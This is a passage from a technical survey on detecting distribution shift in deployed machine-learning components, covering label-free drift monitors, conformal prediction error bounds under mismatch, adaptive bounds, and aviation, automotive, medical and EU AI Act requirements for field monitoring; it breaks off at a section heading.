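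Developers can check calibration with a small labelled sample and adjust the margin. If the filter overestimates accuracy by 4 points on the new data and by 1 point on the test data, a margin of 5 points should shrink by the 3-point difference, to 2. Pouget and colleagues also warn that the filter measures only average accuracy, so it doesn't address applications where single errors matter.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) tracks the share of inputs whose estimated error is above a limit. It uses labelled data to set the limit so that it reliably separates large errors from small ones. This is less demanding than requiring the estimates to be accurate on average, but the limit must still separate large errors from small ones after the data change.

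Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, detect drift by measuring disagreement between models. They train a network whose last layer represents a range of plausible models instead of a single one. For each batch of familiar data, they draw many models from this range and record the highest rate at which any of them disagrees with the main model. In operation, the method raises an alarm if the highest rate for a new batch exceeds, for example, 90% of the recorded rates.

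The method works if the models disagree more on inputs that the main model handles badly, but they may not if they all rely on the same shortcut. With batches of 50 inputs, it detected 99% of harmful shifts in tissue images from different hospitals, 74% in a newer set of everyday photographs and 69% in heart disease records. With batches of ten, the rates were 89%, 40% and 38%. The heart disease results varied widely between repetitions.

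### Monitoring a model in a hospital

Nguyen and colleagues also tested their method on a model that uses hospital records to predict whether a patient will die within 14 days. They trained the model on records from before 2018 and monitored it in half-year periods after that. Its performance hardly fell, and their monitor raised fewer alarms than the other methods. They then trained a model only on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with more and more older patients. Performance clearly fell, and all the monitors detected the shift. Because the researchers created the age shift artificially, this test doesn't show how well their monitor would detect a gradual change in hospital practice.

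When a model predicts whether hospital patients will die within 14 days, the labels arrive late and at different times. The hospital records a death at once, but it must wait the full 14 days to know that a patient has survived. If a monitor used each outcome as soon as it arrived, the most recent labels would all be deaths, and mortality would appear to have risen sharply. The monitor should therefore wait until the full period has passed for every patient in a group. With 50 admissions a day, a test that needs 100 outcomes would take two days to collect the patients and another two weeks to collect their outcomes. A monitor that does not use labels can give an earlier warning, which the hospital can check when the outcomes arrive. Subasri and colleagues combined the two kinds of evidence this way in their Toronto study, though they worked with past records.

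Labels can also be biased, because doctors look harder for a disease in some patients than in others. Suppose 50 patients are developing sepsis and an alarm flags 40 of them. If staff rarely test patients without an alert, they may never diagnose five of the ten missed cases. The alarm will then appear to have caught 40 of 45 cases, or 89%, when it really caught 40 of 50, or 80%. If the hospital cuts back further on testing patients without alerts, the alarm will appear to improve.

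Successful treatment has the opposite effect, because it makes correct alerts look like false alarms. Before anyone acts on the alerts, the alarm in this example makes 105 errors: ten missed cases and 95 false alarms. If early antibiotics then prevent sepsis in 20 of the 40 patients it correctly flagged, the recorded error rate rises from 10.5% to 12.5%. A test for harmful shift could then raise an alarm because the treatment works. Pouget and colleagues mention that nobody can observe what would have happened without a treatment.

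A hospital can reduce the problem by first running the alarm silently, as Wong and colleagues did with the first Epic model. The alerts then can't influence treatment, although doctors still treat patients they suspect of having sepsis. Once the alerts are visible, doctors can review a random sample of patients, including some without an alert, and judge whether sepsis was developing. At the ratio Zhang and colleagues used, a hospital with 100 new patients a day would review about six. The review takes staff time and depends on the doctors' judgement, but it provides the random labelled sample that the statistical correction needs.

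Nguyen and colleagues suggest that hospitals log the monitor's alarms and have data stewards or a model governance committee review them regularly. The committee could then order a closer audit, retrain the model, or run a replacement silently alongside it. Retraining is the riskiest of these options if nobody has checked the labels.

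## Guarantees that allow for a limited mismatch

A drift monitor can raise an alarm only after the data have changed. Engineers can also allow for some change in advance by giving a component an error margin that stays valid as long as the operating data differ from the test data by no more than a stated amount. These margins usually come from conformal prediction, which uses errors on held-out data to bound the next error with a chosen probability.

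### How conformal prediction bounds the next error

Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, explain the basic procedure. Developers measure the component's error on $K$ held-out cases, called the calibration set. For a runway detector, the error could be the distance in pixels between the centre of its box and the true centre. They sort the errors from smallest to largest, $R_{(1)} \le \dots \le R_{(K)}$, and choose

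$$C = R_{(m)}, \qquad m = \lceil (K+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

The next error is then at most $C$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 999 calibration images and $\delta$ = 5%, $m$ is 950. If the 950th smallest error is 12 pixels, the landing system can add a 12-pixel margin to the detector's output.

The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent cases from one distribution meet this condition. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the $K+1$ ranks, so it is among the lowest $m$ with a probability of at least $m/(K+1)$, which is at least $1-\delta$. The guarantee holds regardless of how good the network is or how its errors are distributed, but a bad network gets a wide margin. Conformal anomaly detection gets its false alarm rate from the same argument.

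A finite bound requires $K \ge (1-\delta)/\delta$ calibration cases, which is 19 for 95% coverage and 999 for 99.9%. These probabilities are averages over all possible calibration sets, so the coverage from a single small set can be well below the average. With 19 cases, a 95% bound has a 13.5% chance of covering fewer than 90% of new cases. With 999, its true coverage is usually within 1.4 percentage points of 95%.

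Like the error rate, coverage is an average over operating conditions. A bound that covers 97% of clear images and 57% of foggy ones covers 95% overall when 5% of the images are foggy, but only 81% when 40% are.

### When the calibration images come from a simulator

A larger mismatch can make the bound useless. A spacecraft approaching another can estimate the other's position and orientation from camera images, but reliable labels exist only for synthetic images. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) explains that the calibration set therefore has to be synthetic too. If the network makes larger errors on real images, a bound calculated from its errors on synthetic images is too small. The output does not reveal this, because the bound still has a plausible size.

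*Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026) measures the effect with a network trained on synthetic images. The researchers calibrated 90% bounds on 1,000 new synthetic images and tested them on real images taken under two kinds of lighting. The results below are for one version of the network, trained without altered copies of the images.

| Real images | Orientation errors within the bound | Position errors within the bound |
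|---|---|---|
| Sunlamp | 9–13% | 14–18% |
| Lightbox | 21–27% | 33–35% |

The bound on the orientation error would have to grow from about 0.5 to 2.8 radians (29° to 160°) to cover 90% of the sunlamp images. A bound that wide is valid but useless, since it includes about 78% of all possible orientations.

### Widening the bound for a known difference

If the difference is small and engineers know an upper limit for it, they can correct the bound. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event:

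$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \sup_A \left| P_p(A) - P_q(A) \right|$$

One such event is "the error is at most $C$". If its probability is $\beta$ in the calibration data and the distance is at most $\epsilon$, its probability in operation is at least $\beta - \epsilon$. To guarantee a probability of at least $1-\delta$ in operation, engineers therefore need $\beta = 1-\delta+\epsilon$. For a 95% guarantee and a distance of at most 0.03, they set $C$ to the 98% quantile of the calibration errors instead of the 95% quantile.

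The correction for a finite sample works as before, so $m$ becomes $\lceil (K+1)(1-\delta+\epsilon) \rceil$. With 999 calibration images, the bound is the 980th smallest error instead of the 950th. The last column of the table assumes that the detector's errors follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 6 pixels.

| Largest distance $\epsilon$ | Quantile for a 95% guarantee | Calibration cases needed | Bound |
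|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 19 | 11.8 pixels |
| 0.01 | 96% | 24 | 12.3 pixels |
| 0.03 | 98% | 49 | 14.0 pixels |
| 0.04 | 99% | 99 | 15.5 pixels |
| 0.049 | 99.9% | 999 | 19.7 pixels |
| 0.05 or more | – | No number is enough | None |

A distance of 0.05 allows 5% of operational images to produce errors of any size, even if the calibration set contained nothing like them. Those images alone could account for all the permitted failures, so the bound would have to cover every error the calibration distribution can produce, and no finite sample can establish such a bound.

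This correction has to hold for the worst possible change. In the fog example, the share of fog rises from 5% to 40%, so the distance between the two sets of inputs is at least 0.35, which rules out a 95% guarantee. If engineers know that only the share of fog has changed, they can instead take a quantile of the calibration errors, weighted by their importance weights. Lindemann and colleagues describe this weighted form as less conservative, but it requires known weights and pure covariate shift.

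### Predicting whether a run will meet its requirements

The same correction can apply to a whole flight or robot movement. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) uses it to predict during a run whether the system will meet a requirement. The requirements are in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions over time, which gives each run a margin. If an aircraft must stay above 60 feet, the margin is its lowest height minus 60. A positive margin means the run meets the requirement.

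A network predicts the rest of the run from what the system has done so far. On calibration runs, developers calculate how far the predicted margin exceeds the true one and take the corrected quantile of these differences. During operation, the monitor subtracts this quantile from each predicted margin. For example, if the predicted margin is 15 feet and the quantile is 9 feet, the true margin is at least 6 feet with probability $1-\delta$.

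Zhao and colleagues allow other measures of distance between distributions, called f-divergences:

$$D_f(q,p) = \int f\!\left(\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right) p(x)\,dx$$

where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. If an event has probability $\beta$ in development and the divergence is at most $\epsilon$, the lowest probability it can have in operation, $g(\beta)$, is the smallest $z$ between 0 and 1 for which

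$$\beta f(r) + (1-\beta) f(s) \le \epsilon, \qquad r = \frac{z}{\beta}, \quad s = \frac{1-z}{1-\beta}$$

Here $r$ and $s$ are the factors by which the probabilities of the event and of its opposite change. Apart from the finite-sample correction, engineers need the quantile $\beta$ for which $g(\beta) = 1-\delta$. Choosing $f(z) = \tfrac12|z-1|$ gives the total variation distance and $g(\beta) = \max(0, \beta-\epsilon)$, as derived above. Choosing $f(z) = z \log z$ gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If this divergence is at most 0.05, a 95% guarantee requires about the 99.2% quantile, so a finite bound still exists. This is because the divergence is infinite if operation brings errors that were impossible in development, so engineers who limit it have already assumed that no such errors occur.

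In their main experiment, a simulated robot arm picks up a small box, shows it to a human inspector and puts it down. The box must stay below a speed limit near the inspector. During development, the box started at a random point in a square of 20 by 20 centimetres. For the test, the researchers moved the square by one centimetre along each axis. The old and new squares share 90.25% of their area, so the distributions of starting points differ by 0.0975 in total variation distance. The distributions of prediction errors can't differ by more than the distributions of the runs that produce them, and the researchers estimated the distance between the error distributions at only 0.051.

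Zhao and colleagues aimed for an 80% guarantee and used 1,500 calibration runs, so the correction replaced the 1,201st smallest error with the 1,278th. They report that the uncorrected bound failed under the shift, but they show the coverage only as histograms. A second version of the method bounds each part of the requirement separately, so engineers can see which part is likely to fail. This version's coverage was above the required 80%.

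In a simpler experiment with a simulated aircraft, the standard deviation of the noise in its height rose from 3 to 3.5 feet. The estimated distance was 0.142, most of the 0.2 available for an 80% guarantee. The corrected bound achieved 80% coverage. Without the correction, only the version that bounds each part did, because it is more cautious. Both experiments compare one simulation with another, so they don't show how much a simulator would differ from a real robot.

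Engineers can also use the correction to calculate which states a system can reach. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2024) trains a simple model on simulated runs, calculates every state the model can reach, and enlarges that set by a corrected error bound. If the enlarged set contains no unsafe state and the real distribution is close enough to the simulated one, a real run avoids unsafe states with the chosen probability.

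An earlier version of this approach bounded the error separately for each time step and dimension. For 50 steps in two dimensions, a 95% guarantee would leave each of the 100 bounds a failure probability of 0.0005, which would require 1,999 calibration runs and a total variation distance below 0.0005. Hashemi and colleagues instead use the largest scaled error in each run, so a single bound covers all steps, and the requirements are again 19 runs and a total variation distance below 0.05. Zhao and colleagues use the same idea.

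### Comparing two systems run by run

A distance between distributions can be a poor measure of how differently two systems behave. If a real aircraft always flies exactly one centimetre to the left of the simulated one, the two never produce the same path, and the total variation distance is 1. But the difference hardly matters for a landing. Qin, Hashemi and colleagues (2023), in *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, therefore compare individual runs. They give both systems the same input and measure the distance $d$ between the outputs $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, for example the largest gap at any moment. The systems conform, with tolerance $\tau$ and failure probability $\delta$, if

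$$P\bigl(d(Y_1,Y_2) \le \tau\bigr) \ge 1-\delta$$

This extends the tolerance-based definition of conformance from the first section to systems with random behaviour. To estimate $\tau$, engineers run both systems on the same randomly drawn inputs, calculate the distance for each pair of runs, and take the conformal quantile. With $\delta$ = 5%, they need at least 19 pairs. In one example, 50 pairs gave a tolerance of 0.78 and 3,000 pairs gave 0.71, so the smaller sample made the estimate only slightly more conservative.

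If the systems conform, a requirement that the first one meets carries over to the second with a smaller margin. Let $\rho$ be the margin by which a run meets the requirement. If $\rho(Y_1) \ge c$ with a probability of at least $1-\bar\delta$, then

$$P\bigl(\rho(Y_2) \ge c-\tau\bigr) \ge 1-\delta-\bar\delta$$

The first system's margin is below $c$ with probability at most $\bar\delta$, and the two runs are more than $\tau$ apart with probability at most $\delta$. In all other cases, the second system's margin is at most $\tau$ lower than the first's, because a margin in signal temporal logic never changes by more than the largest gap between the runs.

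Qin and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that must pass through a series of 50 regions. They compared two controllers, with $\delta$ and $\bar\delta$ both at 5%. The first controller had a margin of 0.30 and the tolerance was 0.71. The second controller's margin is therefore at least

$$0.30 - 0.71 = -0.41$$

with a probability of at least 90%. A negative margin can't show that the second controller meets the requirement. When the researchers estimated its margin directly, it was 0.11, so the controller did meet the requirement. The result is correct but too cautious, because it assumes that the two cars are furthest apart at the worst moment and in the worst direction.

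The tolerance doesn't limit how far apart the remaining 5% of runs can be. Qin and colleagues therefore also define a non-conformance risk, $R(d(Y_1,Y_2))$. The risk measure $R$ can be the conditional value-at-risk, which is roughly the average over the worst outcomes. If this risk is at most $r$, then

$$R(-\rho(Y_2)) \le R(-\rho(Y_1)) + r$$

This bound can also be very loose. Two versions of a simulated F-16 had the same measured risk, equivalent to a margin of 62.3 feet, but the risk of their distance was 200.3 feet. From the first version's risk, engineers could conclude only that the second might fall 138 feet below its minimum height.

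The paper also applies the result to plain value-at-risk, which is a quantile, but the proof doesn't hold for it in general. The proof requires the risk of a sum to be at most the sum of the risks, and quantiles can violate this. For example, two independent losses that each occur with probability 4% both have a 95% quantile of zero, but at least one of them occurs with probability 7.8%, so the 95% quantile of their sum is above zero.

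For a runway detector, engineers could simulate thousands of landings and repeat 50 of them with a real aircraft. But with only 50 pairs, $\delta$ can't be lower than 1/51, or about 2%, however many landings they simulate. They could also use the real flights to estimate the margin directly, as in the car example. Run-by-run comparison is most useful when engineers expect to add requirements later, since the same tolerance applies to every requirement.

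### Adjusting the bound during operation

Adaptive conformal prediction doesn't need a limit on the mismatch. It changes the bound according to how often recent errors have exceeded it. At each step $t$, the system uses the $1-\delta_t$ quantile of the errors so far, and then updates

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \gamma(\delta - e_t)$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise. With a target of $\delta$ = 0.1 and a learning rate of $\gamma$ = 0.005, each miss lowers $\delta_t$ by 0.0045, which raises the quantile and usually widens the bound. Each success raises $\delta_t$ by 0.0005. The two effects balance when one step in ten is a miss.

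Whatever happens to the data, the share of misses over the first $T$ steps, $\bar e_T$, satisfies

$$|\bar e_T - \delta| \le \frac{1}{T}\left(1 + \frac{\max(\delta_1,\, 1-\delta_1)}{\gamma}\right)$$

This guarantee is useful only over long periods. With the values above and $\delta_1 = \delta$, the right side is 0.905 after 200 steps, which allows almost any share of misses, and it falls to 0.01 only after 18,100 steps. If the data change suddenly, the bound can also fail about 23 times in a row, or for more than two seconds at ten steps a second, before $\delta_t$ falls from 0.1 to below zero and the bound becomes infinite.

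A long-run average also counts every miss equally, whether the car was alone on the road or about to hit someone. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) weights each miss by its severity, so the bound widens faster after a dangerous miss.

*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) combines adaptive conformal prediction with incremental learning. The monitor predicts whether a car will come too close to an obstacle within the next five steps. When a prediction is badly wrong, the monitor saves the run. Developers later group the saved runs and train an additional predictor for each group. The monitor then selects the predictor that best fits the current situation. The original predictor remains available, so the monitor keeps what it learned about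 familiar situations.

The researchers tested the monitor on two simulated cars. The first was a small F1Tenth racing car that steers through corridors using 21 laser beams, and they removed some beams or added noise. The second drove on a two-lane track with one other car in training and up to five in the tests. Each cell of the table gives the share of violations that the monitor predicted, followed by the share of its alarms that were correct.

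| Method | Five beams missing | Strong noise | Five other cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction without a bound | 48% / 100% | 79% / 97% | 82% / 71% |
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 56% / 85% | 90% / 79% | 90% / 67% |
| Adaptive | 56% / 92% | 96% / 61% | 97% / 54% |
| Adaptive with incremental learning | 94% / 76% | 98% / 79% | 98% / 59% |

With five beams missing, the adaptive bound predicted no more violations than the ordinary one, and all the improvement came from the new predictors. These were trained on runs with the same fault, so the monitor would perform worse the first time beams failed. In the other two cases, the adaptive bound found most of the remaining violations but raised many more false alarms. Incremental learning removed some of these false alarms.

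Lin and colleagues also tested the robust method of Zhao and colleagues, but those results are doubtful. On familiar data for the first car, the robust bound covered 41% of errors and the ordinary bound covered 92%. The robust bound should cover at least as many errors as the ordinary one, because it uses a higher quantile of the same calibration errors.

Adaptive methods also need the correct answer soon after each prediction. The racing monitor receives it after five steps, and Lin and colleagues assume that the monitor has error-free positions for the car and all obstacles. For a sepsis alarm, the diagnosis may take days. A runway detector would need another accurate source for the runway's position, and a landing may be over before the bound has adapted.

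### Finding out how large the mismatch is

The robust methods avoid this wait, but someone has to supply $\epsilon$. To check their method on the robot arm, Zhao and colleagues estimated $\epsilon$ from 800 runs in each setting, but they suggest treating it as a tuning parameter in practice. Hashemi and colleagues also leave the value to the user. The guarantee then holds only if the user's choice is large enough.

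Estimating $\epsilon$ from field data usually takes more data than doing without it. For a bound on a single error, engineers only need to know how much smaller the share of errors below any threshold is in operation than in development. Suppose they know the development errors exactly. To show with 95% confidence that this difference is at most 0.01 larger than measured, a standard inequality requires

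$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2 \times 0.01^2} \approx 15{,}000$$

labelled cases from the field. But if they have just 59 independent ones, they can use the largest error among them as the bound. It covers at least 95% of new cases with 95% confidence, because $0.95^{59}$ is less than 5%. The 800 field runs for the robot arm would have been more than enough to calibrate an 80% bound directly.

Measured differences are also often too large for the correction. Lin and colleagues estimated total variation distances of 0.17 to 0.45 under their changed conditions, but a 90% guarantee requires a distance below 0.1. Even on familiar data, the estimates were 0.14 and 0.16. They conclude that engineers can't assume familiar data will stay within the limit. However, the first car had only about 60 calibration runs, and small samples from the same distribution can differ this much by chance.

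For the spacecraft, coverage of orientation errors fell from about 90% to at most 13% under the sunlamp, so the total variation distance must be at least about 0.77. No correction based on that distance alone could guarantee more than about 23% coverage.

Some researchers instead try to make the calibration data more like the data seen in operation. In *When Environments Shift* (2026), the system observes a property of its surroundings, such as traffic density, and generates matching synthetic calibration runs. This can reduce the mismatch, but the generated runs may still differ from real ones, so the method also applies a robust correction for the remaining difference.

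Calibrating on field data is simpler where labels are available. In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) calibrated camera-based monitors on real driving data from Waymo, and the monitors achieved the promised coverage. The guarantee still assumes that new drives are exchangeable with the recorded ones, and the paper leaves adaptive methods for changing conditions to future work.

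The robust correction can then serve as an allowance for later changes. A developer who calibrates a detector on this year's landings could use the 97% quantile, which keeps a 95% guarantee valid if the distribution of errors changes by up to 0.02 over the next year. The developer would have to choose 0.02 by judgement, but could later use labelled landings from that year to check whether it was too low, and could use a conformal martingale to detect a change before the year was over.

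## What regulators and standards require

A developer who sets a limit for a monitor, or a margin for future changes in the data, must eventually justify that number to a regulator or an independent assessor. Binding laws mostly state a goal, such as representative data, without specifying how to meet it. Methods appear mainly in guidance, proposals and voluntary standards.

| Text | Covers | Status |
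|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 (March 2024) | Aviation, EU | Guidance, not binding |
| NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | Aviation, EU | Proposed |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 (June 2026) | Aviation, EU | Proposed guidance |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Aviation, international | Draft industry standard |
| ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600 | Road vehicles | Published, voluntary |
| Regulation 2022/1426 | Automated vehicles, EU | Binding |
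| FDA guidance on planned changes (December 2024) | Medical devices, US | Guidance, not binding |
| AI Act, Articles 10, 15 and 72 | High-risk systems, EU | Binding, with staggered application dates |

### Aviation: the objectives DM-08 and LM-16

EASA's concept paper covers machine learning that assists people (Level 1) or works together with them (Level 2). It sets objectives for the applicant (the company seeking approval) and lists methods the agency expects to accept as evidence. EASA can refer to the paper in an individual certification project but does not regard it as definitive guidance.

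Before anyone collects data, the applicant writes requirements for it, including completeness and representativeness, and experts review the parameters and ranges of the operational design domain (ODD). The applicant then divides the data into training, validation and test sets and checks each against the requirements. In safety-related applications, the test set must share no data points with the other two. Ideally it consists of real data, with synthetic data for situations such as flight at the aircraft's limits. The runway detector's test set, which was entirely synthetic, would fall short of that ideal.

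An applicant could satisfy the rule about common data points and still have data leakage, because two successive frames from one landing are different data points. To prevent this, the applicant would have to add a stricter requirement, such as splitting the data by runway.

Under Objective DM-08, the applicant confirms near the end of development that the ODD and the data sets were appropriate. This includes checking again that the ODD is right and that the test data cover all of it "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". EASA expects applicants to finish this step only after the model has passed its tests on the hardware that will run it, though they can begin earlier.

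Objective LM-16 requires the applicant to confirm that the tests of the trained model are complete and that the evaluation of its performance covered all pairs of ODD parameters. A later objective, IMP-12, repeats the requirement about pairs for the finished component.

The DLR tried its coverage method on VerticalCAS, a collision avoidance system with five inputs. With the original bins, the ten pairs of inputs have 19,280 combinations of values, compared with about 55 million for all five inputs together. LM-16 is therefore much easier to meet than full coverage, but like any pairwise test, it can miss gaps that appear only in combinations of three or more inputs.

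Two other objectives address a mismatch between development and operational data. The applicant must test the model on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs and give a bound on the difference between its error in development and in operation. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large to be useful for neural networks, and suggests deriving them from a large test set in the meantime. These bounds assume that the data in operation have the same distribution as the sample, so they don't replace the checks on representativeness.

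A developer who reuses a pretrained model must compare the operational design domain it was made for with the new one, and establish that adequate documentation exists. That will be difficult if the supplier withholds the training data. The applicant must also confirm that the system can't learn during operation, because EASA doesn't currently accept systems that do.

### Aviation: what is still a proposal

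NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment through which EASA is consulting on new rules, contains detailed specifications on trustworthy AI that the agency drafted in response to the EU's AI Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA on what the specifications would require. Organisations would have to define each system's operating conditions and make sure that the training, validation and test data represent them accurately. Once a system is in service, they would have to define measurable performance indicators and detect deviations. The ban on learning during operation would remain, so a developer would retrain the model offline and introduce the new version through a documented process.

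*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the proposal was not yet in force. Public comments had closed in March, and EASA still had to respond to them. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA's terms of reference list the regulations the project may affect, including those on crew licensing, air traffic management, aerodromes and drones.

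EASA (2026) published the proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and knowledge. It also covers Level 3 systems, whose users may be remote or absent during operation. A runtime monitor in such a system couldn't rely on a pilot on board to take over.

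In parallel, the European standards body EUROCAE and SAE International are jointly developing an industry standard, named ED-324 by EUROCAE and ARP6983 by SAE. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes it as the first international standard for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish it in June 2026, but *WG-114*, the EUROCAE working group's page, still lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked examples are due in June 2027. Use of the standard will be voluntary, but EASA plans to draw on such standards when it completes its list of acceptable methods.

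### Road vehicles

ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera system missing a pedestrian in low sun. Developers sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They reduce the risk in known hazardous scenarios through design changes and tests, and search for hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of. They continue the search after release by monitoring vehicles in the field.

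ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds requirements for AI. According to slides by the safety consultancy exida (2025), developers must set requirements for their data sets, identify shortcomings in the data, analyse how these could affect safety, and verify the result. Other clauses cover testing the AI system and measures during operation. exida finds that it can be unclear how to meet the data requirements. It recommends identifying the factors in the data that influence the model, checking that the training and test sets cover the full range of these factors, and using the model only within the range of the training data. The recommendation is essentially a coverage check on parameters that engineers choose by studying the model.

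Under UL 4600, the developer writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe, and an independent assessor reviews it. The developer also defines indicators that show whether the claims in the argument remain true in the field. In the fog example, a claim might be that at most 5% of operation takes place in fog. If the recorded share rose to 40%, the indicator would show the claim was false, and the developer would have to revise the argument or restrict the vehicle's use.

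The Dutch research organisation TNO (2025) considers ISO 21448 and UL 4600 insufficient for AI that learns from data, and notes that specifying an operational design domain mathematically is complex. The first criticism applies less to ISO/PAS 8800, which has a clause on data, but exida's reservations suggest that it doesn't fully solve the problem.

None of these three standards is law. In the EU, Regulation 2022/1426 requires approval for fully automated vehicles. The manufacturer must describe the ODD, demonstrate safety to an approval authority before sale, and report on vehicles in service. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the Type Approval of Automated Driving* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025), issued by the EU's Joint Research Centre, gives guidance on the tests and the ODD. In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA intervenes mainly when it suspects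 a defect.

In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft of a broader, global regulation on automated driving and put it forward for a vote in June. The draft would require manufacturers to have a safety management system, a safety case and test results, to monitor their vehicles in service, and to report safety-relevant events.

### Medical devices

A US manufacturer usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a device that could seriously harm patients if it failed. It needs permission again for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining a model can be such a change, which discourages manufacturers from updating it when the data drift.

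Under the FDA's guidance of December 2024, a manufacturer can release updates without a new application if they follow an authorised predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with the original application. It describes the intended changes, the procedure for making and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. For a sepsis alarm, the plan could provide for retraining on records from new hospitals, name the test data, and set the minimum share of septic patients the alarm must catch. The manufacturer couldn't release an update under the plan if it caught a smaller share. A plan can also allow versions that differ between sites, so it could cover fine-tuning at each hospital.

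In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on the whole life cycle of AI devices. It recommends that manufacturers describe their training and test data, show that the data represent the intended patients, and keep the test data independent. It also recommends that they plan how to monitor performance after sale and possible causes of a decline, such as changes in the patients or the inputs. FDA guidance, draft or final, doesn't bind manufacturers.

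*Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of what manufacturers report about FDA-cleared AI devices, recommends that they describe how they will track performance, detect drift and check the quality of inputs and outputs. It proposes a separate section for this information in regulatory summaries. A hospital could then see, before buying an alarm, whether its manufacturer plans to look for drift.

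### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places its strictest requirements on high-risk systems, which include many medical devices with learned components. A sepsis alarm could therefore be subject to those requirements.

**Article 10** requires training, validation and test sets to be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible, in view of the system's purpose. They must also reflect the setting in which people will use the system, including its geography. An alarm trained only on American records might therefore need European ones, because American and European hospitals order tests differently. The provider, usually the manufacturer, must identify gaps in the data and record its assumptions about what the data represent. These are the domain assumptions $D$ that developers often leave unwritten.

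**Article 15** requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. The provider must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how that was measured. Backup systems can contribute to robustness. Unlike EASA, the Act allows a system to keep learning after sale, but the provider must limit the risk that the system's biased outputs distort its later training data.

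**Article 72** requires the provider to monitor the system after sale according to a written plan. The provider must collect and analyse performance data, partly from the organisations that use the system, and evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. Those requirements include Article 10, so the evaluation arguably has to cover whether the original data still represent the patients. EU law on medical devices already requires monitoring after sale, and manufacturers can combine the two sets of monitoring.

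The Act mostly applies to aircraft and cars indirectly, through the laws of their own sectors. Article 108 obliges the European Commission to take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it makes aviation rules on AI. Those requirements include Articles 10 and 15 but not Article 72, on monitoring, which is in a later chapter. Monitoring duties for a runway detector will therefore depend on the aviation rules.

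*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a reprint of the EU AI Act with an introduction, states that the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and that most provisions apply two years later. Under the 2024 text, the requirements for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so providers can't rely on the 2024 text alone when planning.

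### Who must show that field data still match

In each sector, the company that makes the product remains mainly responsible. The table shows which binding laws require it to act and what the newer or voluntary texts would add.

| Sector | Who must act | Binding trigger | Consequence | Added by proposals, guidance or voluntary standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, EU | Holder of the design approval | Failures, defects and other occurrences in service | Investigation and correction, which EASA can order | Performance indicators and detection of deviations |
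| Road vehicles, US | Manufacturer | A safety defect | Recall and free repair | Field monitoring and indicators tied to the safety case |
| Medical devices, US | Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions | Report to the FDA, correction or recall | Monitoring for drift, with planned updates |
| High-risk systems, EU AI Act | Provider | Evidence that the system no longer meets the requirements | Correction, withdrawal, deactivation or recall | Harmonised standards on how to comply |

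In the first three rows, a failure or defect triggers the legal duty, not a difference in the data. That works for a car that hits a towed truck, because someone notices the crash. It works poorly for a sepsis alarm that gradually misses more patients, because staff may never learn that an alert was missing. The AI Act comes closest to requiring a comparison, but Article 72 requires data on performance, which the provider can't calculate until the correct answers are known.

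The manufacturer also depends on information that users hold, such as when a hospital changes a blood test or which airports an airline has added to its routes. Article 26 of the AI Act requires such users to monitor the system as the instructions describe, and to suspend its use and inform the provider if they have reason to think it poses a risk. To the extent that they control the input data, they must also ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. If the Act had applied to the Toronto hospital that began ordering fewer BNP tests, the hospital would arguably have had to consider how this affected its mortality model.

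For a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) drew up questions that the authorities could ask applicants. One is how the applicant will detect and manage data drift after deployment. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) also recommends that providers specify in advance which changes require a new evaluation, and that they update their safety argument whenever they retrain the model or the operating conditions shift. Specifying these changes in advance would make it harder for a provider to explain away an inconvenient alarm.

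### Numerical thresholds or the applicant's judgement

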